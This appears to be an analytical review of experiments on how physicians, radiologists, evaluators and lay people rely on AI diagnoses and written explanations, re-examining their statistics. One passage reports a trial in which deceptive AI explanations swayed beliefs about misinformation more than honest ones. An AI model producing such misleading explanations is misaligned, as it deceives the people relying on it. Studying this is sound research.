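No group worked without advice, so the experiment can't show how many errors the advice caused. The researchers chose some of the X-rays because their abnormalities were in places physicians often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A physician who misses a small pocket of air at the top of a lung would probably have missed it without advice. Such a physician may accept a wrong diagnosis after making a real effort to check the image, which is over-reliance but not necessarily deference.

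Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who followed all the wrong advice "susceptible" and suggest that some physicians are consistently so. But each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, and chance alone would produce nearly the same pattern. If every non-task expert had the same 62% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 39% would accept both and 14% would reject both, close to the observed 42% and 17%. For radiologists, the expected figures are about 25% each, compared with the observed 28%. The results therefore show little sign of a stable trait, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

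Physicians in both groups were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong. Many who followed wrong advice may therefore have had some doubt about it. They had no option to refer the case to a colleague, as they could in a hospital.

### Right advice with arrows

In 2023 Gaube and colleagues tested whether showing physicians the evidence for a diagnosis would help. They gave the same eight cases to 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists. This time all the advice was right. In half of each participant's cases, arrows on the X-ray marked the area that supported the diagnosis. The analysis included only six cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical problem removed the arrows from another.

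The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-task experts (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Non-task experts who received advice with arrows, supposedly from an AI, were right 86.8% of the time, almost as often as radiologists who received advice without arrows, supposedly from a colleague (88.0%).

These results don't establish that arrows help non-task experts more than radiologists. The effect was significant only for non-task experts, but the difference between 5.7 and 3.4 points is small, and the researchers' model didn't test it. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them substantially too.

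A more basic problem is that all the advice was right, so accuracy measured only whether physicians agreed with it. The arrows may have helped physicians see abnormalities they would otherwise have missed. They may also have made the advice look better supported, in which case an arrow pointing to a harmless shadow could have been just as persuasive. Both effects would raise scores when all the advice is right, so telling them apart requires giving physicians some wrong advice.

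Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal system and, with so few cases, errors might have led participants to dismiss the adviser as incompetent. They still think their participants would have failed to reject wrong advice, because physicians accepted right advice without arrows about as often as in the 2021 experiment (p = 0.09 for the difference). But how often people accept right advice is a poor guide to how often they accept wrong advice. In the 2021 experiment, radiologists accepted more right advice and less wrong advice than the other physicians did.

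Comparing the two experiments suggests that errors damage an AI's reputation more than a colleague's. Participants in 2021, who also saw wrong advice, rated the AI's right advice 4.96 on average, compared with 5.28 in 2023. Average ratings of the human radiologist's right advice were almost identical, at 5.28 and 5.26. However, the two samples were different and were collected two years apart.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, lists 33 studies that explicitly measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust but only six that explicitly measured the effect on safety. Two of those six found a negative effect. Arrows are only one way to explain a diagnosis, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) examine the impact of different formats.

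### Skin diseases and a language model's reasons

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, tested explanations written by a language model and included wrong AI answers. The participants were 153 primary care physicians (with an average of six years in practice), 320 medical students and 623 lay people. Primary care physicians see skin complaints but are not specialists in them, and the study had no comparison group of dermatologists. The detailed statistics are in the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). Its main figures match those that DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports from the journal version.

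Everyone judged 12 photographs, but the tasks differed. Lay people read a short tutorial and then decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI got 10 of the 12 right. Physicians and students had to name the disease and could enter three diagnoses, starting with the most likely. Most of their photographs showed one of four diseases, such as Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin, and the rest showed one of 30 other conditions. The AI got an average of 9.5 of the 12 right. Nobody received the patient's history or could examine the patient, so the physicians had much less information than usual.

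The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support:

- the AI's diagnosis with its stated confidence, and no reasons
- a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the diagnosis
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation

An image-recognition system made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V each photograph and its diagnosis, and asked for a short list of visible reasons for the diagnosis. Even wrong diagnoses therefore came with supporting reasons. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

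The experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, and reconsidered their decision after the AI's answer had disappeared.

### What wrong advice did to each group

The AI raised lay people's overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. When it gave only a diagnosis, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points if the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points if it was wrong. When it added a written explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. The explanations therefore made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The increases in the gain and the loss were jointly significant (p = 0.032), but neither was significant separately.

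One example shows why the wrong explanations were hard to resist. The AI mistook a dysplastic nevus, an odd-looking but benign mole, for a melanoma. Its explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and the tutorial had taught participants the usual signs. They could see some asymmetry in the photograph and conclude that the explanation was right, because they lacked the experience to know that a benign mole can also be asymmetric.

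The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI and 33.0% with it. The share of cases with a right diagnosis anywhere among their three entries rose from 16.1% to 59.6%. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of support they had.

Written explanations seemed to help the physicians least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the diagnosis alone. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT, where several of the researchers work, reports that clinicians performed best when they received only the prediction. This is true of the averages, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with an explanation to 4.4 points better. The experiment therefore gives no sign that adding an explanation improved physicians' accuracy, but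 it doesn't show that it reduced accuracy either.

Among physicians who read the AI's explanations, those who were more confident tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49. Without any AI, the correlation was only 0.08, a significant difference (p = 0.018). DHInsights takes this to mean that the explanations also gave physicians a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious. However, nearly all the physicians did badly without the AI, which left little variation in accuracy for confidence to correlate with. The correlation may be higher with explanations partly because the AI's answers spread the scores out.

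### Whether the physicians were resilient

Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice, but it doesn't follow that they "caught AI errors", as Zewe says they did. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, emphasises the steady accuracy and describes expertise as a firewall.

Physicians' initial diagnoses were wrong in almost nine cases out of ten. In those cases, switching to the AI's diagnosis could not lower their accuracy, even if the AI was also wrong. The preprint includes some images on which physicians followed the AI to a wrong answer, but it doesn't report how often this happened.

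Harm could have appeared in very few cases, because only physicians who answered before seeing the AI had an unaided answer that could change from right to wrong. If the random assignment put half of the 153 physicians in this group, and each saw 2.5 wrong AI diagnoses, they made about 190 decisions with wrong advice. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, they would have started with the right diagnosis in about 22 of those decisions, or five or six for each kind of support. That is far too few to show whether written explanations mislead physicians more than bare diagnoses do.

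Physicians may also have looked resilient because they were reluctant to put any AI diagnosis first. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, so a physician who always entered its diagnosis first would have scored about 79%. The physicians scored 33%, so they put its diagnosis first in at most a little over 40% of the cases where it was right. Their three-entry scores suggest that they often added it lower on the list. If they treated the AI's wrong diagnoses the same way, they kept many of them out of first place without recognising the errors.

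The researchers recorded every diagnosis the physicians typed, so they could still compare, without a new experiment, how often physicians adopted the AI's right and wrong diagnoses.

The contrast with lay people is weak evidence because their scores had much further to fall. They had two options and began with the right one about 70% of the time, so when wrong advice changed their minds, their scores usually fell. Xu and colleagues recognise that the two tasks aren't comparable, so they recruited medical students to do the physicians' task.

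The comparison between physicians and students is the best evidence that physicians were resilient. After adjustment for other differences, the share of "deferential" participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). Among physicians, no group with more experience differed reliably from the group with one to three years. The preprint therefore doesn't show the steady relation that Columbia DBMI describes when it says resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience. The comparison with students also depends on how Xu and colleagues define "deferential."

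### Who counts as deferential

Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right, and always gave wrong answers when it was wrong. The definition doesn't require participants to give the same answer as the AI, so a physician who consistently ignored the AI but couldn't recognise the diseases would also meet it.

About 74% of physicians who ignored the AI would still have counted as deferential. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting two given cases wrong and a 69% chance of getting three wrong, and most physicians saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses. Students who ignored the AI and knew less than the physicians would have counted as deferential even more often. The 6.7-point gap between the two groups may therefore reflect differences in knowledge of skin disease, greater willingness to follow the AI, or both.

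The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were already less skilled. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI's answers, compared with 72.5% for the others. Among physicians, the adjusted gap was 19.4 points. In Zewe's article, Xu concludes that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

The definition would produce such a gap even if everyone were equally skilled, because participants who happen to recognise an image that the AI gets wrong raise their unaided score and also become less likely to count as deferential. Suppose that every lay participant, working alone, has a 73% chance of being right about each image the AI gets right and a 52% chance for each image it gets wrong, and that wrong advice lowers the 52% to 35%. These values match the average scores and losses in the experiment.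 About 42% of participants would then count as deferential, with an average unaided accuracy of 65%, and the others would average 73%. Xu and colleagues found almost exactly these figures, so their result for lay people can be explained without a difference in skill.

For physicians, the same reasoning explains part of the gap. If they were all equally skilled and all ignored the AI, those who counted as deferential would still be about 9 points less accurate unaided than the others. The groups probably did differ in skill, since about 10 points of the gap remain. But more skilled physicians are also more likely to get a case right when the AI is wrong, however willing they are to defer, so this measure can't establish a link between low skill and deference, though one is plausible.

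One result suggests that the measure does capture some real deference. The physicians answered a few short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, if a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 40 days, it covered half the loaf on day 39, not day 20. For each additional point on this test, the share of deferential physicians was 6.8 percentage points lower (p = 0.004). Test scores had no reliable relation to diagnostic accuracy, so a habit of questioning one's first answer may matter separately from medical knowledge.

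Even if less skilled people do defer more, they may be right to do so. After the physicians saw the AI's answers, the accuracy gap between the deferential group and the others shrank from 19.4 points to 7.6 and was no longer significant. Among lay people, it shrank from an adjusted 8.2 points to 2.8. People who are often wrong on their own have the most to gain from an AI that is right in four cases out of five, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

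### Seeing the AI's answer first

Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing a case themselves. If an AI system gives its diagnosis first, physicians may search the image for features that fit it and examine the rest less thoroughly.

Xu and colleagues report that the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis and written explanation came first. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the firewall and says that physicians became noticeably more likely to defer. In their articles, neither Columbia DBMI nor Zewe mentions how uncertain the result is. An even split of the 153 physicians would put about 19 in each combination of order and support, so a difference of 19 points would be three or four people.

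The table gives the differences after Xu and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and time taken. A positive number means more participants counted as deferential when the AI's answer came first.

| AI support | Physicians (points) | 95% interval | Lay people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | −0.2 | −17.3 to 16.8 | 9.7 |
| Heat map | 9.9 | −5.2 to 25.1 | 9.9 |
| Similar photographs | 9.0 | −12.5 to 30.5 | 9.8 |
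| Written explanation | 12.1 | −4.4 to 28.6 | 7.4 |

For physicians with written explanations, the adjusted difference is 12.1 points, but its interval includes zero (p = 0.150), and none of the other differences is significant either. Written explanations had the largest estimated effect among physicians, though only slightly larger than those of heat maps and similar photographs, and the smallest among lay people. These results don't support the idea that fluent explanations are especially dangerous when they come first.

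Seven of the eight estimates point in the same direction, which makes some effect of order more credible than any single estimate does. The inability of some physicians to recognise the diseases is also less of a problem here, because the researchers assigned the order at random, so these physicians should have been about equally common in both groups.

The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Physicians who answered first were 2.0 points less accurate than those who saw the AI's diagnosis first (95% interval from 9.1 points less to 5.0 points more). Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their data suggest that this does little harm, but don't show that it improves the final diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues suggest showing the AI's advice only when a physician asks for it.

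### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In a 2021 study, physicians outside their specialty accepted most of the wrong advice they received. Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that wrong advice did not seem to affect such physicians, and they acknowledge that this result contrasts with earlier findings on physicians who aren't dermatologists. Differences in study design may explain much of the disagreement.

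| | Chest X-rays (2021) | Skin diseases (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-task experts | 127 internal and emergency physicians | 153 primary care physicians |
| Specialists for comparison | 138 radiologists | None |
| When the advice appeared | Always before the physician answered | Before or after, at random |
| Unaided accuracy | Not measured | 11.5% |
| Wrong advice | 2 of 8 cases | About 2.5 of 12 cases |
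| Score for rejecting wrong advice | Always right | Right only with the correct diagnosis |

The scoring makes the largest difference. Suppose the primary care physicians had accepted 62% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, as the 2021 physicians did, whether or not their own first answer was right. Under the 2021 scoring, their accuracy on those images would have been 38%. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, it would have fallen from 11.5% to 4.4%, a loss of only seven points.

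Xu and colleagues found no loss even of that size. This is some evidence that the few physicians who began with the right diagnosis usually kept it, although other physicians may have hidden a loss by reaching the right diagnosis on a second look. Consistent with this, Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and catch bad explanations by checking the AI against it. But the clinicians' own diagnoses were wrong in almost nine cases out of ten. Checking the AI against a wrong diagnosis may lead a clinician to reject a right answer, and may not help her recognise a wrong one.

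The timing of the advice may also explain some of the difference. All the physicians in the 2021 study saw the advice before giving any answer. In the skin study's before-and-after comparison, the physicians had already committed to a diagnosis and may have been more reluctant to change it.

The X-ray study is better evidence for comparing specialists with non-task experts, because both groups judged the same cases with the same advice. The specialists were much better at telling right advice from wrong. The skin study is better evidence of how much non-task experts can gain from AI, because it measured their accuracy without it. An AI that was right in about four out of five cases nearly tripled the accuracy of their first diagnosis, and they would have gained much more by always following it.

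Neither study varied how fluently the advice was written. In the 2021 X-ray study, right and wrong diagnoses came with the same kind of written findings. In the skin study, the same language model generated explanations for both right and wrong diagnoses, and the researchers compared them only with pictures or with no explanation. Physicians' difficulty telling right advice from wrong in the X-ray study therefore can't be attributed to fluency. They may have struggled because they couldn't see on the X-ray what a radiologist would have seen.

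## What a written explanation adds to a bare answer

To find out what written reasons add, researchers have to compare people who see an AI's answer with reasons to people who see only an answer. The results of these experiments seem to conflict. People screening health innovations followed the AI more when it gave reasons, but their decisions did not improve. Radiologists did best when the AI explained its reasoning step by step.

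### Reasons to check and reasons that only persuade

A physician who reads only the diagnosis "pneumonia" from an AI can only agree or disagree. If the AI adds that the lower left lung is cloudy, she can look there and see whether the evidence supports the diagnosis. A reason is checkable if the reader can compare it with evidence and knows what follows from the result, so checkability depends on the reader as well as the text. The same reason is merely persuasive to a physician who can't tell a cloudy lung from a harmless shadow. She learns nothing by looking, but she may still find the diagnosis more believable because it came with a reason.

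The two effects should leave different traces in what readers accept.

| Effect of the reasons | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers can check them | Readers accept more | Readers accept less | Rises |
| They only persuade | Readers accept more | Readers accept more | Stays level or falls |

Suppose a reader accepts 70% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones when the AI gives no reasons. The reader's d′, a measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, is then about 0.5. Reasons the reader can check might change these rates to 80% and 30%, which raises d′ to about 1.4. Persuasive reasons might change them to 80% and 62%, which leaves d′ at about 0.5.

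Checkable and persuasive reasons can both improve accuracy, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that readers checked anything. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a reader who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one 40% of the time. She would get 60 cases right with bare recommendations, about 70 with checkable reasons, and 67 with persuasive ones. At these rates, persuasion would reduce her accuracy only if the AI were right less than about a third of the time.

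MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The experiments below test a milder danger, because they used explanations a model wrote to support its actual answer.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report a field experiment from the first round of judging in MIT Solve's 2024 health equity competition. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community, whom the researchers call community screeners. They judged whether 48 proposals were good enough to go on to the next round, making 3,002 decisions in all, about 13 per evaluator.

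The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or a recommendation with written reasons. The scoring guide contained objective criteria, which concern facts, and subjective ones, which call for personal judgment. An objective criterion might be whether a working prototype exists, and a subjective one whether the idea is promising.

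Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal with AI support than without it, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Adding reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria. When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. This is probably because evaluators can check objective criteria, such as whether there is a prototype, without the AI's reasons. They can't look up whether an idea is promising, so the AI's argument may be enough to persuade them.

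Higher adherence would be welcome if it led to better decisions, but decision quality is hard to judge here because nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out. The newest version of the study compares evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this version, bare recommendations improved decisions compared with screening without AI, but recommendations with reasons did not. An earlier version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found that both kinds of recommendation improved on screening without AI. In both versions, recommendations with reasons did no better than bare ones.

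The new version also shows that the reasons did harm when the AI recommended rejection. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow these recommendations, some of which were wrong, so evaluators turned down more proposals that the panel wanted to advance. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business summary of the study, adds that evaluators advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have turned down. Rejections therefore show the persuasive pattern, in which people follow both good and bad recommendations more often.

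Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time, whether or not it gave reasons. Evaluators who had no AI agreed with it 54% of the time, by coincidence. If these figures are right, reasons hardly changed how many recommendations people followed in total. Their main effect was that more of the recommendations people followed were rejections.

Experts and community screeners responded to the reasons in much the same way. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they had a tie to MIT Solve as an employee, financial sponsor or reviewer, so a sponsor with a background in banking would count as an expert on a proposal for a blood test, while a haematologist among the volunteers would not. Many people in both groups were probably judging proposals outside their own field, but the researchers did not compare each person's training with the subject of each proposal.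 The result therefore shows that familiarity with the organisation made little difference to how people responded, but not whether knowledge of the subject would have.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation overrode it more often, particularly when it came with reasons. Closer reading may have exposed mistakes. But the researchers acknowledge that evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to overrule the AI.

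De Freitas and colleagues recommend withholding an AI's reasons when people screen ideas. That makes sense if a wrong rejection is final and has serious consequences. It would be poor advice where readers can use the reasons to find errors, as radiologists in one study appear to have done.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. They had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses freely instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model:

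- a standard answer, with one diagnosis and at most a brief reason (63 words on average)
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each (209 words)
- a step-by-step explanation that led to one diagnosis (189 words)

Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations from the AI were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% interval from 5.3 to 19.2). The standard answer and the ranked list brought gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, neither significant. The standard answer was nearly a bare recommendation, so it is the relevant baseline for judging what the reasons added. Radiologists who received the steps were right 7.2 points more often than those who received the standard answer (interval from 0.3 to 14.2).

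Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to checking. They argue that radiologists who see the steps can better judge whether to follow the AI or override it. Adherence to wrong diagnoses seems to support them at first:

| AI output | Adherence when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|
| Standard answer | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 30.4% |

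The steps look far safer than the list, but radiologists who saw them accepted no fewer wrong diagnoses than colleagues who saw the standard answer, which gave them almost nothing to check. This suggests that radiologists did not use the steps to find mistakes.

The step-by-step group's advantage came from cases where the AI was right. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave the standard answer. From the reported percentages and group sizes, we calculate that radiologists accepted 340 of 368 correct diagnoses with steps (92%) and 320 of 360 with the standard answer (89%). These accepted diagnoses make up 73.9% of all decisions in the step-by-step group and 66.7% in the standard group, and this 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole advantage. Corrected AI errors contributed about equally to both groups' scores, though the step-by-step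 group had one fewer wrong diagnosis to correct.

Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made it right more often, so part of the benefit came from a better AI. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this influence in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did better with the steps than with the standard answer (p = 0.016). But the steps had no significant effect when the analysis included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with steps, 89.6% with the standard answer and 95.8% with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

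Another result suggests that radiologists did not check the explanations carefully. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was also right and in 94.0% if the explanation contained errors. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the steps, which would be sensible for a specialist. It would also mean that the steps did not work in the way the researchers propose.

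In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for years arrived with four days of pain in it. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver and changes in the spine, and surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. She had a melanoma that began inside the eye. The step-by-step explanation reached this diagnosis, but its step on confirmation by pathology cited only the removal of the eye and no laboratory result. The ranked list of five diagnoses put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma, so a radiologist using the list would have had to reject all five and think of melanoma independently.

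Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists so often followed the list when it was wrong because a list of five looks complete, so readers may stop searching beyond it. That is plausible, but the 80.0% and the 30.4% come from different sets of cases. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, while the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in four. Radiologists might also have made the same mistake in some of those seven cases without AI.

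### Clinicians who are not radiologists

The experiment in *Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the situation of experts working outside their own field. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added, and 20 with both.

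Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support, but the effect of written explanations varied with the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the AI was right but gave a poor explanation, participants who saw only text were 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw only a heat map. In both situations, participants who saw only text tended to agree with the AI. Agreement was 67.3% with text alone and averaged 63.8% with the other kinds of support.

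Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, so Kayser and colleagues could test whether correct explanations protect readers from the AI's errors. When the AI's finding was wrong, participants who read a largely correct explanation agreed with the finding about 10 points more often than those who read no explanation. A true description of a shadow on the lung can accompany a wrong account of its cause, much as the asymmetry of a benign mole accompanied a wrong diagnosis in the dermatology experiment, so someone who checks only whether the description fits the image will be reassured.

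When good explanations went with right answers and poor ones with wrong answers, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 7.1 points over text alone. This may be because the map shows where to look and the text describes what should be there, so a clinician can check both against the X-ray. When good explanations went with wrong answers and poor ones with right answers, the combination appeared to lower accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). A clinician using such a system cannot tell which case applies.

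Participants could not tell from experience which kind of AI support helped them most. They ranked the AI with text alone highest on average, and judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same underlying model made the predictions for both.

### Narrative explanations in 2026

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 lay participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest read one in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty.

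Neutral explanations made participants follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and reliance fell back when the language became extreme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those given neutral explanations and 23% of those given either kind of persuasive explanation, but these differences could be due to chance.

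The experiment is one of the few that separate the effect of style from the effect of reasons. Reasons in plain prose increased reliance, and more forceful prose did not increase it further. Readers may have noticed the exaggeration and distrusted it. The neutral explanations were presumably easy to read too, so the result is about forcefulness rather than fluency. The participants were also lay people, and professionals used to restrained writing might react more strongly to exaggeration.

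Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persuasion Paradox* that the same kind of support can have different effects in different tasks. In one experiment, 27 university students in science and technology worked out the missing panel in three-by-three visual puzzles. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either written reasons or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

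In two larger experiments, separate groups of 20 students received different kinds of AI support. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. On visual puzzles, students who saw its answer with written reasons scored 57.0%, little better than the 53.5% of those who saw only the answer. When the AI was wrong, those given reasons found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the model gave to each option. Written reasons helped much more on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

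| Support on the LSAT questions | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with the AI's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with reasons by LSAT experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

This is the clearest example of the pattern expected when people can check the reasons. Students accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, though they still failed to correct over half of its errors. Each student saw only four errors, so much of the benefit could have come from a few questions with obviously bad reasons.

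Cohen and colleagues originally argued that fluent explanations systematically raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy, and substantially suppress people's ability to recover from an AI's errors. In a revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they report no statistically significant differences in error correction between the kinds of AI support on the visual puzzles, and conclude that the best support depends on the task. This softer claim fits the data better, since the LSAT results contradict any general rule that written reasons mislead.

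### Why reasons helped in some experiments and not in others

Time pressure is one possible explanation. A working paper by Lane and Boussioux (2025), with the same title as the conference version of the MIT Solve study, links the effect of reasons to the mental load of rapid screening. Evaluators with many proposals to get through may accept a coherent argument instead of reading the proposals closely themselves. The radiologists had no time limit. But time alone can't explain the results, because Kayser and colleagues' clinicians took about 43 seconds per X-ray with text and 36 seconds without any explanation, yet were still worse at resisting wrong advice with text than with a heat map. They may have spent the extra seconds reading the text. None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so the effect of time pressure remains a guess.

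Format probably matters more than length. The ranked lists and step-by-step explanations for radiologists were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the large gap in adherence. A step-by-step explanation argues for one answer, which the reader can accept or reject. A list also gives alternatives, and a reader who doubts the first entry is likely to move on to the second. That helps if the right answer is on the list, as it was in 16 of the 20 cases, and hinders if it isn't.

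The most consistent difference between the experiments is whether readers could compare the AI's reasons with evidence in front of them. The text of the LSAT questions contained everything needed to test an argument, and the AI's reasons were also in words, so a student could look for the sentence that supported each step. The visual puzzles were also self-contained, but readers had to translate a verbal account of shapes and positions back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this extra work may explain the weaker results, but note that the experiments also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations.

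In two experiments, people could check the facts in an explanation but had to trust the inference drawn from them. With Marusich and colleagues' tables, a reader could confirm that a student studied for five to ten hours a week and had never failed a class, but not how strongly those facts predict a pass. Similarly, on the subjective criteria at MIT Solve, evaluators could confirm that a proposal contained what the AI described, but not that this made the idea a poor one.

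Specialist knowledge also matters for that inference, and it determines how much of this evidence applies to experts outside their field. Students need no legal training to follow an LSAT argument. An internist reading the step-by-step account of the woman with the blind eye could confirm the patient's history and notice that removing an eye for tissue does not show what the tissue contained. The internist could not judge as well as a radiologist whether the mass on the scan looked like a melanoma, so that step could persuade her without her being able to check it properly.

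No study has yet tested the same AI answers, with and without explanations, on both specialists and non-task experts. Spitzer and colleagues came close. They analysed 57 general radiologists on all 20 cases, and 66 radiologists with a subspecialty, such as brain or abdominal imaging, only on cases that matched it. (Some people belonged to both groups.) In their own area, subspecialists did better with the AI's step-by-step explanations than with no AI, but this analysis does not show how they respond outside it. The same subspecialists also diagnosed the other cases, and Spitzer and colleagues have published the anonymised data, so anyone could now compare how often brain specialists accepted wrong diagnoses of brain scans and of abdominal scans, with and without the explanations. The numbers would be small, and a brain specialist is far better prepared for an abdominal scan than an internist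 is.

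## Checking an explanation without specialist knowledge

An internist who cannot judge a mass on a scan can still look up the claims in an AI's explanation, question the AI about them, open its sources and look for contradictions. These checks are useful if they lead her to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many right ones, but they may only make her more confident. Most experiments on these checks tested lay people, so they show how well the checks work for readers who don't know the subject, but not whether professional training makes the checks work better.

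### Searching the web

The best-known test of experts searching outside their own field is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023 and designed to be "Google-proof". People with doctoral training in a question's field answered it, as did people with similar training in other fields, who could use the web freely. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the specialists were right 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The outsiders averaged more than half an hour per question.

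AI systems have since outscored both groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on GPQA Diamond because scores have saturated. The two human figures seem to come from a larger set that includes easier questions, so the outsiders would probably trail AI by even more on the same questions.

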